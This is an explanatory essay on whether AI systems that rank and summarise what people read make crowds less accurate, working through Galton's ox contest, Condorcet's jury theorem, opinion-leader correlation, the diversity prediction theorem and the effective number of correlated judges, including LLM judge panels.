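# Does AI Curation That Rewards Coherence Make Crowds Less Accurate?

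## What is being asked, and where AI now selects what people read

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of many people's combined judgments to be more accurate than most of their individual judgments. It depends on people making different mistakes, so that one person's high guess offsets another's low one. AI systems now rank, filter, summarise or label much of what people write before others see it, a practice known as AI curation. If these systems favour contributions that are well written, coherent and similar to one another, they may remove the differences that make crowds accurate. They may also improve a crowd's judgment, because much of what a filter removes is noise.

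### Galton's ox

The standard example of a wise crowd comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England. Visitors paid sixpence for a card on which to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards, discarded thirteen that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) treated the median, or middle guess, as the voice of the people because, he reasoned, a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He reported a median of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb.

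Both figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found a true weight of 1,197 lb and a median guess of 1,208 lb, an error of 11 lb, or a little under 1%. The mean guess was 1,197 lb, exactly the true weight. But at least half of the competitors missed by 35 lb or more, since a quarter guessed 1,162 lb or less and another quarter guessed 1,236 lb or more. Only one person guessed the exact weight.

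An error, in this setting, is a guess minus the truth. It has two parts:

guess = truth + shared bias + personal scatter

Suppose the organisers had posted the weight of last year's much heavier ox, and this had raised every guess by 50 lb. The mean would then have been 1,247 lb, and ten thousand more entries would not have corrected it. Averaging removes scatter, the part of each error that differs from person to person, but leaves a shared bias unchanged. The guesses at Plymouth had a standard deviation of about 62 lb. If they varied independently, the mean of 787 guesses should typically fall within 62/√787, or roughly 2 lb, of the value they centred on. It was partly luck that they centred on the true weight and that their mean matched it to the pound.

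The condition "if their scatter was unrelated" matters a great deal. People's errors are independent when, given the truth, knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict another's. If a rumour spreads along a row of farmers, their errors are no longer independent, and two neighbours' guesses carry less information than two strangers' would. Galton thought his competitors were fairly free of such influence, describing their judgments as "uninfluenced by oratory and the like", but nobody recorded what they said to each other around the ox.

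Nobody recorded who the competitors were, either. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that Galton had measured the opinion of experts. Galton replied that 800 competitors were too many, and the wildest guesses too far off, for most of them to have been experts, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this. He suggested adding a line for "Occupation" to future cards. We therefore cannot tell from the contest how much of the crowd's success came from variety and how much from expertise.

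More people guessed too high than too low, 434 against 352, but the low guesses were further off, so the errors balanced in the mean. Filtering out the extreme guesses at both ends would have made the estimate less accurate because, as Wallis points out, such trimming moves it from 1,197 lb towards the median of 1,208 lb. The contest shows that guesses that look foolish individually can help keep an average accurate, though a single contest is no argument against trimming in general.

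### Three things called coherence

The word "coherence" covers three properties, and a curator could reward any of them without the others. Polish is how fluent and tidy the writing is, regardless of content. Internal consistency is how well one person's statements or probabilities fit together without contradiction. Agreement is how much different people say the same thing.

Imagine that a town closes its bridge on 1 May and the local newspaper asks readers online how long the repair will take. Asha writes, in faultless prose, that such projects finish within eight weeks and that residents can expect to cross again at Christmas. Ben uses no capitals and misspells "bearings", but his comment is consistent. He allows ten weeks for the deck and then sixteen for the bearings, which cannot go in earlier, so he expects the repair to take twenty-six weeks and the bridge to reopen at the end of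 October. Carol and Dev both say twelve weeks. Carol adds that the bridge will be open for the June regatta, and Dev adds that his cousin on the crew expects to be there until autumn.

A curator that rewards polish ranks Asha first, even though her dates are inconsistent (eight weeks from 1 May ends in June). One that rewards internal consistency ranks Ben first. One that rewards agreement puts Carol and Dev at the top because their answers match, although each answer contradicts itself. None of these criteria measures how long the repair will take, and Ben's correct arithmetic doesn't make his estimate of sixteen weeks any more accurate.

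### The worry as a chain of claims

The argument that AI curation makes crowds less accurate needs four claims to hold together:

1. AI curators favour coherence, in at least one of its senses.
2. This favour removes independent contributions or minority views, or pushes them out of sight.
3. The errors that remain in the crowd become fewer in kind and more alike.
4. The crowd's combined answer, whether a vote, an average or a solution, gets further from the truth.

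Any of these can fail while the others hold. A feed that ranks posts by the anger they provoke may not favour coherence. Favouring coherence may also remove nothing that matters. Galton's only filter, a crude test of polish, discarded illegible cards, and it did no harm so long as bad handwriting was unrelated to bad guessing. If a filter removes fifty accounts that all repeat one rumour, the remaining errors are less alike than before. Even where errors become more alike, the answer can improve if each remaining judge is good enough; a panel of butchers who trained under the same master might still guess better than the whole Plymouth crowd.

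Curation can select whose contributions count, as Galton did when he sorted the cards, or what people read before they make up their minds, as someone could have done by posting a notice beside the ox. Most public feeds do the second. Nobody averages the posts on a social network, but people read them before they vote, forecast and buy.

The worry that AI curation makes crowds less accurate applies only to questions with a true answer, such as a weight, a date or whether a reported event took place. Whether a town should have a bridge is not such a question. A curator could treat the people arguing about it unfairly, but could not make them collectively less accurate.

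Thirty researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Gordon Pennycook, raise a broader version of this worry in the position paper *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026). They describe three mechanisms by which AI could damage a society's capacity to form accurate beliefs. One is persuasion and manipulation, and another is the habit of handing one's thinking to a machine. The third, which is closest to the chain above, is a feedback loop in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output, which narrows the range of ideas available to both. They argue that this loop already drives homogenization, in which people's contributions, or the things they see, become more alike, and that it may also lead to fragmentation.

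Homogenization alone does not show that a crowd has become less accurate, because a population that converges on the truth also grows more alike. People who split into camps may become more similar within each camp but less similar overall, which could make the crowd's average judgment more or less accurate. Yang and colleagues do not consider decline inevitable, and they think AI could be an "unprecedented lever" for better collective reasoning, though not by default.

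*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that search and report for people. An agent's output depends on the data it can access, how it divides its attention and what it retrieves. Heavy reliance on such agents could therefore foster "monocultures", in which certain ways of gathering information and weighing evidence crowd out the rest.

### Feeds, comments and search answers

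The best-documented large system is the "For You" feed of X, formerly Twitter. For the version it released on 15 May 2026, X (2026) sets out the steps. The system first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the whole network, where a similarity search picks posts that lie close to the user's past behaviour. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models (LLMs, AI systems that learn from text to write, judge, rank and summarise it), then estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in fifteen different ways. X adapted this model from Grok-1, an LLM from its sister company xAI. The reactions include liking, replying, reposting, lingering, blocking and reporting, and the score of a post is their weighted sum:

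score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Another step lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, and the user is shown the highest-scoring posts. Separate AI classifiers check for spam and policy breaches.

So the stated target is predicted reaction, and the formula has no term for polish, internal consistency or agreement. The ranking model also scores each post without access to the other candidates, which rules out a direct bonus for agreeing with them. The model can still favour coherence indirectly if users tend to like coherent posts and it learns that pattern, but users may equally well react to something else. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports research that found the feed favours posts meant to anger people.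 For a feed of this type, the claim that AI curators favour coherence needs evidence, and some of the evidence is against it.

How much outsiders can check has changed over the year. When X published an earlier version of the code, researchers complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that it did little to help anyone understand the platform. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* explained part of the difficulty. Older versions had contained visible preferences, such as one for posts by X's owner, Elon Musk, but any such preferences are now inside the trained model, where reading the code does not reveal them. In August X added details of the model's configuration, its filters and its core ranking system, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Bell (2026)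 reported in *X is testing a tool that will let users see if their...* that X had also begun testing a tool that tells users whether the platform has limited their posts.

Users now follow the weights from release to release. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick read the December 2026 code as giving a predicted like 0.708 points and a predicted tap on "not interested" −55.72, so one predicted tap cancels almost 79 predicted likes. This is one user's reading, and the weights keep changing. In October, Musk announced that the feed would stop relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Even exact weights don't show which qualities of a post make the model predict a like.

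X also selects among replies. Since July 2026 it has boosted replies from people the reader follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*), which sorts comments by acquaintance, regardless of how they are written. According to Mick's reading, X also applies automatic 30-day labels to replies, including one for gibberish and one for "llm slop", meaning worthless machine-written text. The gibberish label penalises a lack of polish, while the slop label applies to text that is often fluent but empty. X separately runs Community Notes, in which users attach corrections to posts and an algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

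Meta describes the goal of Facebook's feed more generally, as showing people posts from the "people, interests, and ideas that you find valuable". It says the feed mixes posts from friends, groups and pages with recommended posts from strangers, and that prediction models personalise the order. "Valuable" here means valuable to the individual reader, so a feed could fully meet this goal whether it left its readers as a group better or worse informed.

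Search engines now answer many queries with a passage that an LLM has composed from web pages. The system selects twice, first when it retrieves pages and again when it extracts material from them, and readers cannot tell from the answer which pages were left out or why. The answer merges contributions that a feed would show one by one. If many people ask the same question and get much the same answer, any mistake in it reaches all of them, like the notice beside the ox. LLMs also summarise responses to public consultations for officials.

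### The pressure of volume

Filtering appeals to people who run public forums because contributions have begun to outgrow the time available to read them. arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before journal review, depends on volunteer moderators. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two, and AI tools helped drive the rise. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time, which Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and procedures.

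The cap limits the number of papers regardless of their content, so it is not AI curation and favours neither polish nor agreement. It most restricts the people who write the most. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit and that moderators' time, rather than the amount of research under way, now determines how much science enters the record. Unless it finds more volunteers, a forum in this position can limit contributions without regard to content or have a machine do some of the reading, and a machine that selects texts by reading them has to favour some over others.

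## Majority votes and what a shared influence does to them

Galton's competitors guessed a number, but many questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a bridge is safe to reopen. People usually settle these by majority vote. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved that a majority can be far more reliable than any of its members if the voters are independent. Later researchers studied what happens when the voters all listen to the same source, which may now be an AI curator.

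### Condorcet's jury theorem

An odd number of people, n, vote independently on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. Each person has the same probability p, greater than one half, of being right. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as n grows.

The chance is a sum over every possible correct majority:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k greater than n/2

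Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing them from the n voters. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 11 such voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. As the group grows, the share of correct votes tends to be closer to 60%, so it falls below half less often.

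A large crowd's majority vote can be very accurate even if each voter is only slightly better than a coin toss. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives the example of voters who are each right 51% of the time. A majority vote among 250 of them is right 62% of the time, and among 10,000 it is right 98% of the time. When voters are usually wrong, majority voting makes the group less accurate than its members. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 of them is right about 2% of the time.

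Equal competence is the easiest condition to relax. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority in a very large crowd is still almost certain to be right if members are right more than half the time on average, although adding someone much less competent than the others can make a small group less accurate. Independence is harder to secure, because people who vote by secret ballot can't copy each other's votes but may still have been influenced by the same newspaper.

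### One leader whom many people copy

The statisticians Boland, Proschan and Tong modelled this problem in 1989 by adding an opinion leader, who picks an answer but does not vote. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgment, which is right with probability p. A voter's chance of being right therefore depends on the leader:

- If the leader is right, it is π + (1 − π)p.
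- If the leader is wrong, it is (1 − π)p, because only the voters who ignore the leader can be right.

A very large crowd gets the right answer whenever this chance is above one half. It can overrule a mistaken leader only if (1 − π)p > 1/2, which rearranges to

π < 1 − 1/(2p)

The threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17, for voters who are right 60% of the time, and 0.44 for voters who are right 90% of the time. It does not depend on the leader's accuracy. Below the threshold, a large enough crowd is almost certain to be right however bad the leader is. Above it, a very large crowd is right only as often as the leader.

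Suppose that the leader is right 80% of the time and π is 0.2, just above the threshold for 60% voters. When the leader is right, each voter is right 68% of the time, and when the leader is wrong, 48%. The average is 0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 48%, or 64%, so every voter gains four percentage points by listening. What happens to the majority depends on the size of the group:

| Number of voters | Majority right, no leader | Majority right, with leader |
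|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 81% |
| 51 | 93% | 87% |
| 101 | 98% | 87% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

The leader makes groups of up to about thirty more accurate and larger groups less accurate. With the leader present, accuracy peaks at around fifty voters and then declines. When the leader is wrong, a group of 11 has a 45% chance of a correct majority, because each voter is right almost half the time. The chance falls to about 10% for a group of 1,001 and approaches zero for very large crowds.

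Each voter does better by listening to the leader, so none would notice the damage from their own results. A town council of eleven would be right to encourage it. Listening to the leader makes the majority less accurate only in groups of more than about thirty, and the loss grows as more people vote.

### The curator as leader

An AI-written answer at the top of a page of search results fits this model fairly well, with π as the share of readers who accept the answer without looking further. If readers would be right 60% of the time on their own, and a little more than one in six copy the answer instead, the majority of a very large group will almost certainly be wrong whenever the answer is wrong.

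A social feed fits less well. It ranks posts and usually gives no verdict of its own, so it influences a vote only when the posts it puts first persuade readers. A personalised feed may push different readers towards different answers. It would then act more like many small leaders, whose errors can cancel out, than like one leader.

The leader in the model also judges the question without consulting the crowd, whereas a curator works from what people have already written. The ranking can therefore pass an early mistake on to later readers, which may start a cascade in which each answer influences the next. The voters in the model copy at random, but real readers may ignore an answer that looks wrong to them, and Estlund's defence of deference depends on that ability.

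### How much correlation is too much

Nobody can easily observe how often voters copy a leader, but researchers can measure how far people's errors move together, which is the error correlation ρ. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates one into the other. The leader links two voters' errors only when both of them copy, which happens with probability π². If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation is simply

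ρ = π²

so that π = 0.2 gives ρ = 0.04. If the leader has a different accuracy, r, and the voters reach an accuracy of m after copying, Karge's more general formula is

ρ = π² × r(1 − r) / (m(1 − m))

In the worked case the correlation is 0.04 × 0.16 / (0.64 × 0.36), or about 0.028. It is easy to overlook because learning that one voter was right raises the chance that another was right only from 64% to 65%. Yet this correlation lowers a very large crowd's chance of a correct majority vote from near certainty to 80%.

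In 1992 the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed that a majority of correlated voters is still more accurate than a single voter as long as the average correlation between pairs stays below a limit. For a very large group the limit is (1 − 1/(2p))², the square of the threshold for copying. In the worked case voters are right 64% of the time, so the limit is about 0.048. The actual correlation, 0.028, is below that, and the large crowd is right 80% of the time. Ladha's result covers any pattern of dependence, but it shows only that the majority beats one person, not that it is certain to be right.

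How much harm an influence does depends on more than ρ. Suppose the leader is no better than the voters and π is 0.2, so that ρ is 0.04. If everyone is right 60% of the time, a mistaken leader lowers the voters' accuracy to 48%, and even the largest crowd is right only 60% of the time, the same as one person. If everyone is right 70% of the time, a mistaken leader lowers the voters' accuracy only to 56%, and the crowd's accuracy still approaches 100% as it grows.

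A positive correlation between votes can even make a small group more accurate. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes three advisers who are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.52. All three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two on 30%, and none on 20%. Their majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three independent advisers of the same accuracy, because their errors are concentrated on questions the majority would get wrong anyway. Measuring a curator's effect therefore requires knowing how accurate people remain when the curator is wrong, as well as how closely their votes are correlated.

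### Shared evidence without copying

Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, so if one witness lies convincingly, all of them are more likely to vote for the wrong verdict. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the truth to be the last influence the votes share. In a courtroom, and in many expert panels, the last shared influence is instead the body of evidence. A larger jury can interpret that evidence more reliably, but it can't correct for what is missing from it.

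Among cases with the same evidence and circumstances, jurors' remaining errors may well be independent. But in some sets of such cases the evidence is misleading and most jurors are wrong, so Condorcet's other condition, competence, fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence, since assumptions that make one plausible tend to make the other implausible.

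Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore proved a more modest theorem, that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". They let voters' competence vary with the circumstances of each question, and assume that it is at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall short by that amount. Under this assumption, larger groups are more accurate, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling equal to the probability that the circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral.

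Suppose the available evidence is good on four questions in five and misleading on the fifth. Each voter is right 70% of the time when the evidence is good and 30% of the time when it is misleading. Overall, one voter is right 62% of the time, a majority of 11 voters about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 80%. Even a million voters do no better than 80%. Unlike the crowd with the opinion leader, this one never gets less accurate as it grows. The opinion-leader case breaks Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition because voters were right 48% of the time when the leader was mistaken, and there was no equally frequent case in which they were right 52% of the time.

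If an AI summary is all that most voters read about a question, it becomes their shared evidence, even if they all think hard about it and none of them adopts its wording. A curator that finds better evidence can raise the ceiling on the majority's accuracy, say from 80% to 90%, but giving one summary to people who used to read different sources can impose a ceiling where there was none. Which effect is larger depends on how good the summary is and how varied people's reading was before.

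Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this also gives a reason to value discussion. In Condorcet's version, a large enough crowd of barely competent people is as accurate as a crowd of experts, so educating them hardly matters. When the available evidence limits how accurate a crowd can be, people who pool what they know may become more accurate even as their judgments become more alike.

### Estlund's defence of deference

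Several philosophers and political scientists had assumed that voters who share an influence cannot be independent. Estlund replied that independence depends on whether one voter being right makes another more likely to be right, and that two people can both defer to a leader without this happening.

His example has a leader who is right 80% of the time and two voters who are each right 60% of the time. Over 100 questions, the leader is right on 80. Both voters are right on 26 of these, exactly one is right on 48, and neither is right on 6. On the 20 questions the leader gets wrong, both voters are right on 10 and both are wrong on 10. Each voter agrees with the leader on 60 questions, more than the 56 expected if their answers were unconnected. Yet both voters are right on 36 questions, which matches the 60% × 60% expected if the two voters were independent of each other.

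The example works because the voters choose well when to follow. Estlund compares two readers who each vote with a newspaper's editorials seven times out of ten. One departs from the paper where she knows it has blind spots, while the other departs from it effectively at random. He shows that the second kind of deference, which he calls blind, destroys independence except in special cases, such as when the leader is infallible. Deference does not itself threaten independence when voters agree with the leader at least half the time and, by adding some wisdom of their own, are right at least as often as they agree.

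However, his example does not extend to large crowds. Each voter in it is right 62.5% of the time when the leader is right and 50% of the time when the leader is wrong, so the share of correct votes must vary with whether the leader is right. Among many independent voters, that share hardly varies. Its variance is 0.24/n for n independent voters, but the leader alone contributes a variance of 0.0025, so the example can hold for at most 96 voters. Estlund left open how often real voters meet his conditions. His defence may hold for a committee, but a crowd of thousands is not independent if its accuracy rises and falls with one fallible source, even if each member listens wisely.

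A good source doesn't protect against this either. *Are good leaders truly good*, a paper on opinion leaders as sources of information, argues that good leaders may harm collective judgment and bad leaders may improve it. People have a reason to listen to a reliable leader, and if enough of them do, their beliefs become correlated. By the same reasoning, an AI answer that is usually right could correlate a large crowd's errors more than a poor one that readers have learned to ignore.

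### When unsure voters stay silent

In the cases so far, everyone votes and the shared influence changes how they vote, but a filter can also change who votes. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves a jury theorem for agents, human or artificial, who may abstain. Each agent has a fixed accuracy that it does not know. It does a series of practice tasks, learns after each one whether it was right, and updates its estimate of how likely it is to be better than a coin toss. On the final task, it votes only if that estimate exceeds a set level.

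The majority of those who vote approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, under several conditions:

- The agents' judgments are independent, and the final task is of the same kind as the practice tasks.
- Agents receive accurate feedback on their past answers.
- Their average accuracy before any filtering stays above one half by some fixed margin.
- The required confidence is not so high that competent agents hardly ever vote.

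Karge also simulated groups in which half the agents were right 35% of the time and half 75%. Each agent completed 19 practice tasks and needed a confidence of 50% to vote. Under these settings, about 99% of the stronger agents and 9% of the weaker ones vote, which raises the voters' average accuracy from 55% to about 72%. With fifty agents, the majority is then right roughly 99% of the time, up from roughly 73%. In the simulations, the filter still helped when the weaker agents began with too much confidence and the stronger ones with too little. Very strict filters made the results worse because they also excluded competent agents.

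Since the average accuracy is already above one half, the majority in a large enough crowd of independent agents would be nearly certain to be right without any filter. The filter lets a far smaller group reach the same accuracy. Unlike withdrawing, handing one's vote to a trusted neighbour can concentrate influence in a few people and recreate the opinion leader.

The simulation supports the case for curation, but its filter uses records of past accuracy. An AI curator that knew how each contributor's earlier claims had turned out could apply a similar test. One that selects for polish, internal consistency or agreement would have the same effect only if that quality went along with accuracy. Karge also leaves correlated sources to later work, so the proof doesn't cover a filter that removes weak voters and makes the remaining ones more alike.

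### What visible disagreement shows

People often read disagreement among advisers as a sign that something is wrong, but even excellent independent advisers disagree a good deal. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often an observer will see a split with at least two advisers on each side. For K independent advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance is

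P(split) = 1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

The subtracted terms cover the panels in which everyone agrees or only one adviser dissents. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, all 20 are right in about 12% of cases and exactly 19 in about 27%. The remaining 61% or so of panels split, even though the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Less accurate voters split more often. A group of 11 who are each right 60% of the time splits in about 97% of votes.

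If a panel divides much less often than this formula predicts, its members may not be independent. Sasahara and colleagues call the shortfall a dissent deficit. They simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time and whose errors had a common source. Independent panels would split on 95% of questions, but the simulated panels split on 82.5% when the correlation in the underlying model was 0.2 and on 63% when it was 0.5. Smaller panels of independent advisers would split at similar rates, which is the idea behind an effective number of judges. All 14 independent advisers would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions, while the simulated advisers were all wrong about once in 2,000 questions at a correlation of 0.2 and once in 66 at 0.5.

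A dissent deficit can arise without a shared influence. Easy questions produce agreement among independent people, and some mixtures of strong and weak advisers can too, so an investigator has to allow for both. Some forms of dependence also do not reduce dissent. Sasahara and colleagues give an example of four positively correlated advisers who split on 40% of questions, compared with 26% if they were independent.

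The test is also poor at detecting mild influence. In the opinion-leader example, groups of 11 split about 93% of the time, compared with about 95% for independent voters of the same accuracy. An investigator would need hundreds of votes or more to detect that difference, even though the influence behind it is enough to limit a very large crowd's accuracy to 80%. Frequent dissent therefore does not prove that people judged independently, though a lack of dissent can reveal strong dependence.

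The size of the minority also matters. If voters are independent and equally accurate, and the two answers are equally likely at the outset, the odds that the majority is right are (p/q)ᵈ, where p is each voter's chance of being right, q is the chance of being wrong, and d is the majority's lead in votes. The majority of a 14-person panel is right about 94% of the time if each member is right 70% of the time. If the vote is known to be 8 to 6, the probability that the majority is right falls to 84.5%.

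A curator that reports only that "most commenters think the bridge is safe" hides how the votes split, because the statement is true of both an 8 to 6 vote and a 13 to 1 vote. If the curator also hides the dissenting comments, readers can't tell whether people agreed independently, copied one source or only appear to agree because opponents were filtered out. A platform that keeps the original votes can still compare the rate of splits with the rate expected from independent voters, and Sasahara and colleagues recommend recording how votes divide before a system combines them. They also recommend keeping a minority answer visible when it warns of a serious risk, even if the system presents a single reconciled answer.

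## Averaged estimates and what a filter does to them

A vote shows which side a person takes, while a numerical estimate also shows how far from the truth they are. One wild guess can move an average a long way, which is a reason to filter such guesses out. But removing them can make the average less accurate if they were offsetting errors in the opposite direction.

### The diversity prediction theorem

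Let s₁ to sₙ be the estimates of n people, c their mean and θ the true value. Each person's error is their distance from the crowd's mean plus the mean's distance from the truth:

sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ)

Squaring both sides gives

(sᵢ − θ)² = (sᵢ − c)² + 2(sᵢ − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

Now average this over all n people. The middle term vanishes because distances from a mean always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

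(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem in *Leveraging Diversity*. "Diversity" here means only the variance of the estimates, not the backgrounds of the people who gave them. For Galton's ox, Page's figures are 0.6 = 2,956.0 − 2,955.4, so the diversity cancels almost all of the individual error.

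The mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, because the variance of their estimates is never negative. It can still be larger than the squared errors of the best members.

The theorem's equation is an identity. It holds for any list of numbers, including random ones, and any change to the list can alter both terms on the right, so the theorem doesn't show that adding diversity makes a crowd more accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) similarly describes the theorem as trivial and often misapplied. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to using the formula as an argument for deferring to the majority.

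If three guesses are 90, 95 and 105 and the true value is 100, their mean is 96.7 and its squared error is about 11. Adding a fourth guess of 40 raises the diversity from 39 to 631 and the crowd's squared error to 306. Adding 110 instead raises the diversity only to 62.5 but makes the mean exactly right, because it offsets the crowd's underestimate. Any fourth guess between about 97 and 123 would bring the mean closer to the truth, and any guess outside that range would move it further away.

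### One filter, two crowds

The same arithmetic applies to removing people. Suppose the true value is again 100 and five people guess 70, 90, 95, 105 and 140. Their average is exactly 100, and a filter that keeps only the middle three guesses makes it less accurate by lowering it to 96.7. If the highest guess is 190 instead of 140, the five guesses average 110, and the same filter improves accuracy because the middle three still average 96.7.

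| Guesses | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 90, 95, 105, 140 | 530 | 530 | 0 |
| 70, 90, 95, 105, 190 | 1,830 | 1,730 | 100 |
| 90, 95, 105 (after filtering either crowd) | 50 | 39 | 11 |

In the first crowd, the filter cuts the average individual error by more than 90% but makes the combined answer worse. The 140 was the least accurate guess, but it offset three low ones. In the second crowd, the 190 pulls the average too high, and the filter reduces the crowd's squared error from 100 to about 11.

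We can't tell from the guesses alone which case applies. If the true value were 110, the average including the 190 would be exactly right, and removing that guess would raise the squared error from 0 to about 178. Trimming outliers therefore relies on an assumption about where the true value lies. That assumption is often reasonable, since a very extreme guess may be a typing error or a joke. But trimming always makes the remaining guesses agree more closely, whether or not their average is more accurate.

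### The effective number of judges

The theorem describes one set of answers after the truth is known. To judge a filter in advance, one needs the error to expect over many questions. Page gives a formula for this too:

expected squared error of the mean = B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n) × Cov

B is the crowd's average bias, Var is the average variance of individual errors, and Cov is the average covariance, which measures how far two people's errors move together. If everyone's errors have the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then Cov = ρσ². The part of the formula after B² becomes the error variance of the mean:

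σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding people shrinks only the second term in the brackets. However large the crowd, an error variance of ρσ² remains.

The decision theorists Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler turned this limit into a count of people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The mean of m independent judges has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

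n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is positive, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ. A correlation of 0.05 limits any crowd to the equivalent of 20 independent judges, and a correlation of 0.2 limits it to five. Twenty people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to 4.17 independent judges, and adding a twenty-first person with the same correlation raises that only to 4.20.

The ceiling assumes that newcomers are as correlated with the crowd as its existing members are with each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns against treating it as a bound for other patterns of correlation. If the twenty-first person is equally accurate but makes errors unrelated to everyone else's, the effective number in a plain average rises to about 4.55. That increase is more than ten times what another person as correlated as the rest would add. With the best possible weighting, the independent newcomer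 would add one whole judge to the effective number. A filter that removes people for differing from the rest may remove people like this, although being different doesn't make someone accurate.

Experts' judgments often correlate because they draw on the same evidence. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated yearly advertising sales from the same five pieces of information. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The *Time* figure can't be used directly in the formula, which needs the correlation between errors, because estimates also correlate when they all follow the truth.

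In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's estimate is a weighted average of the available cues plus random noise. The estimates become more correlated when the cues resemble each other or the experts weight them alike, and less correlated when there is more noise. A curator could therefore raise the correlation by steering readers to the same cues or by helping them interpret those cues with less noise. The second change would make each reader more accurate.

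The effective number can be far smaller than the actual number in panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLMs from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, with the majority label of 100 human annotators as the right answer, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

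A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, reports that a panel of 21 AI judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 independent judges but outperformed every individual configuration. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a family already on the panel.

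### When a filter breaks even

A filter that keeps the more accurate people reduces σ², which helps. It also reduces n and may raise ρ, both of which hurt. Imagine a hundred people whose errors each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.05. The error variance of their mean is

1 × (0.05 + 0.95/100) = 0.0595

A filter keeps twenty of them, whose individual error variance is only 0.6. If the correlation stays at 0.05, the result is

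0.6 × (0.05 + 0.95/20) = 0.0585

The crowd is now slightly more accurate, by about 2%. If the filter also selects people who make similar mistakes, so that ρ rises to 0.2, the result is

0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8/20) = 0.144

That is almost two and a half times the error variance of the unfiltered crowd, although each remaining person is much more accurate than the unfiltered crowd's average member. The two crowds would be equally accurate if ρ among the remaining twenty were about 0.052. If ρ did rise to 0.2, the twenty people would need an individual error variance below about 0.25 to match the original hundred.

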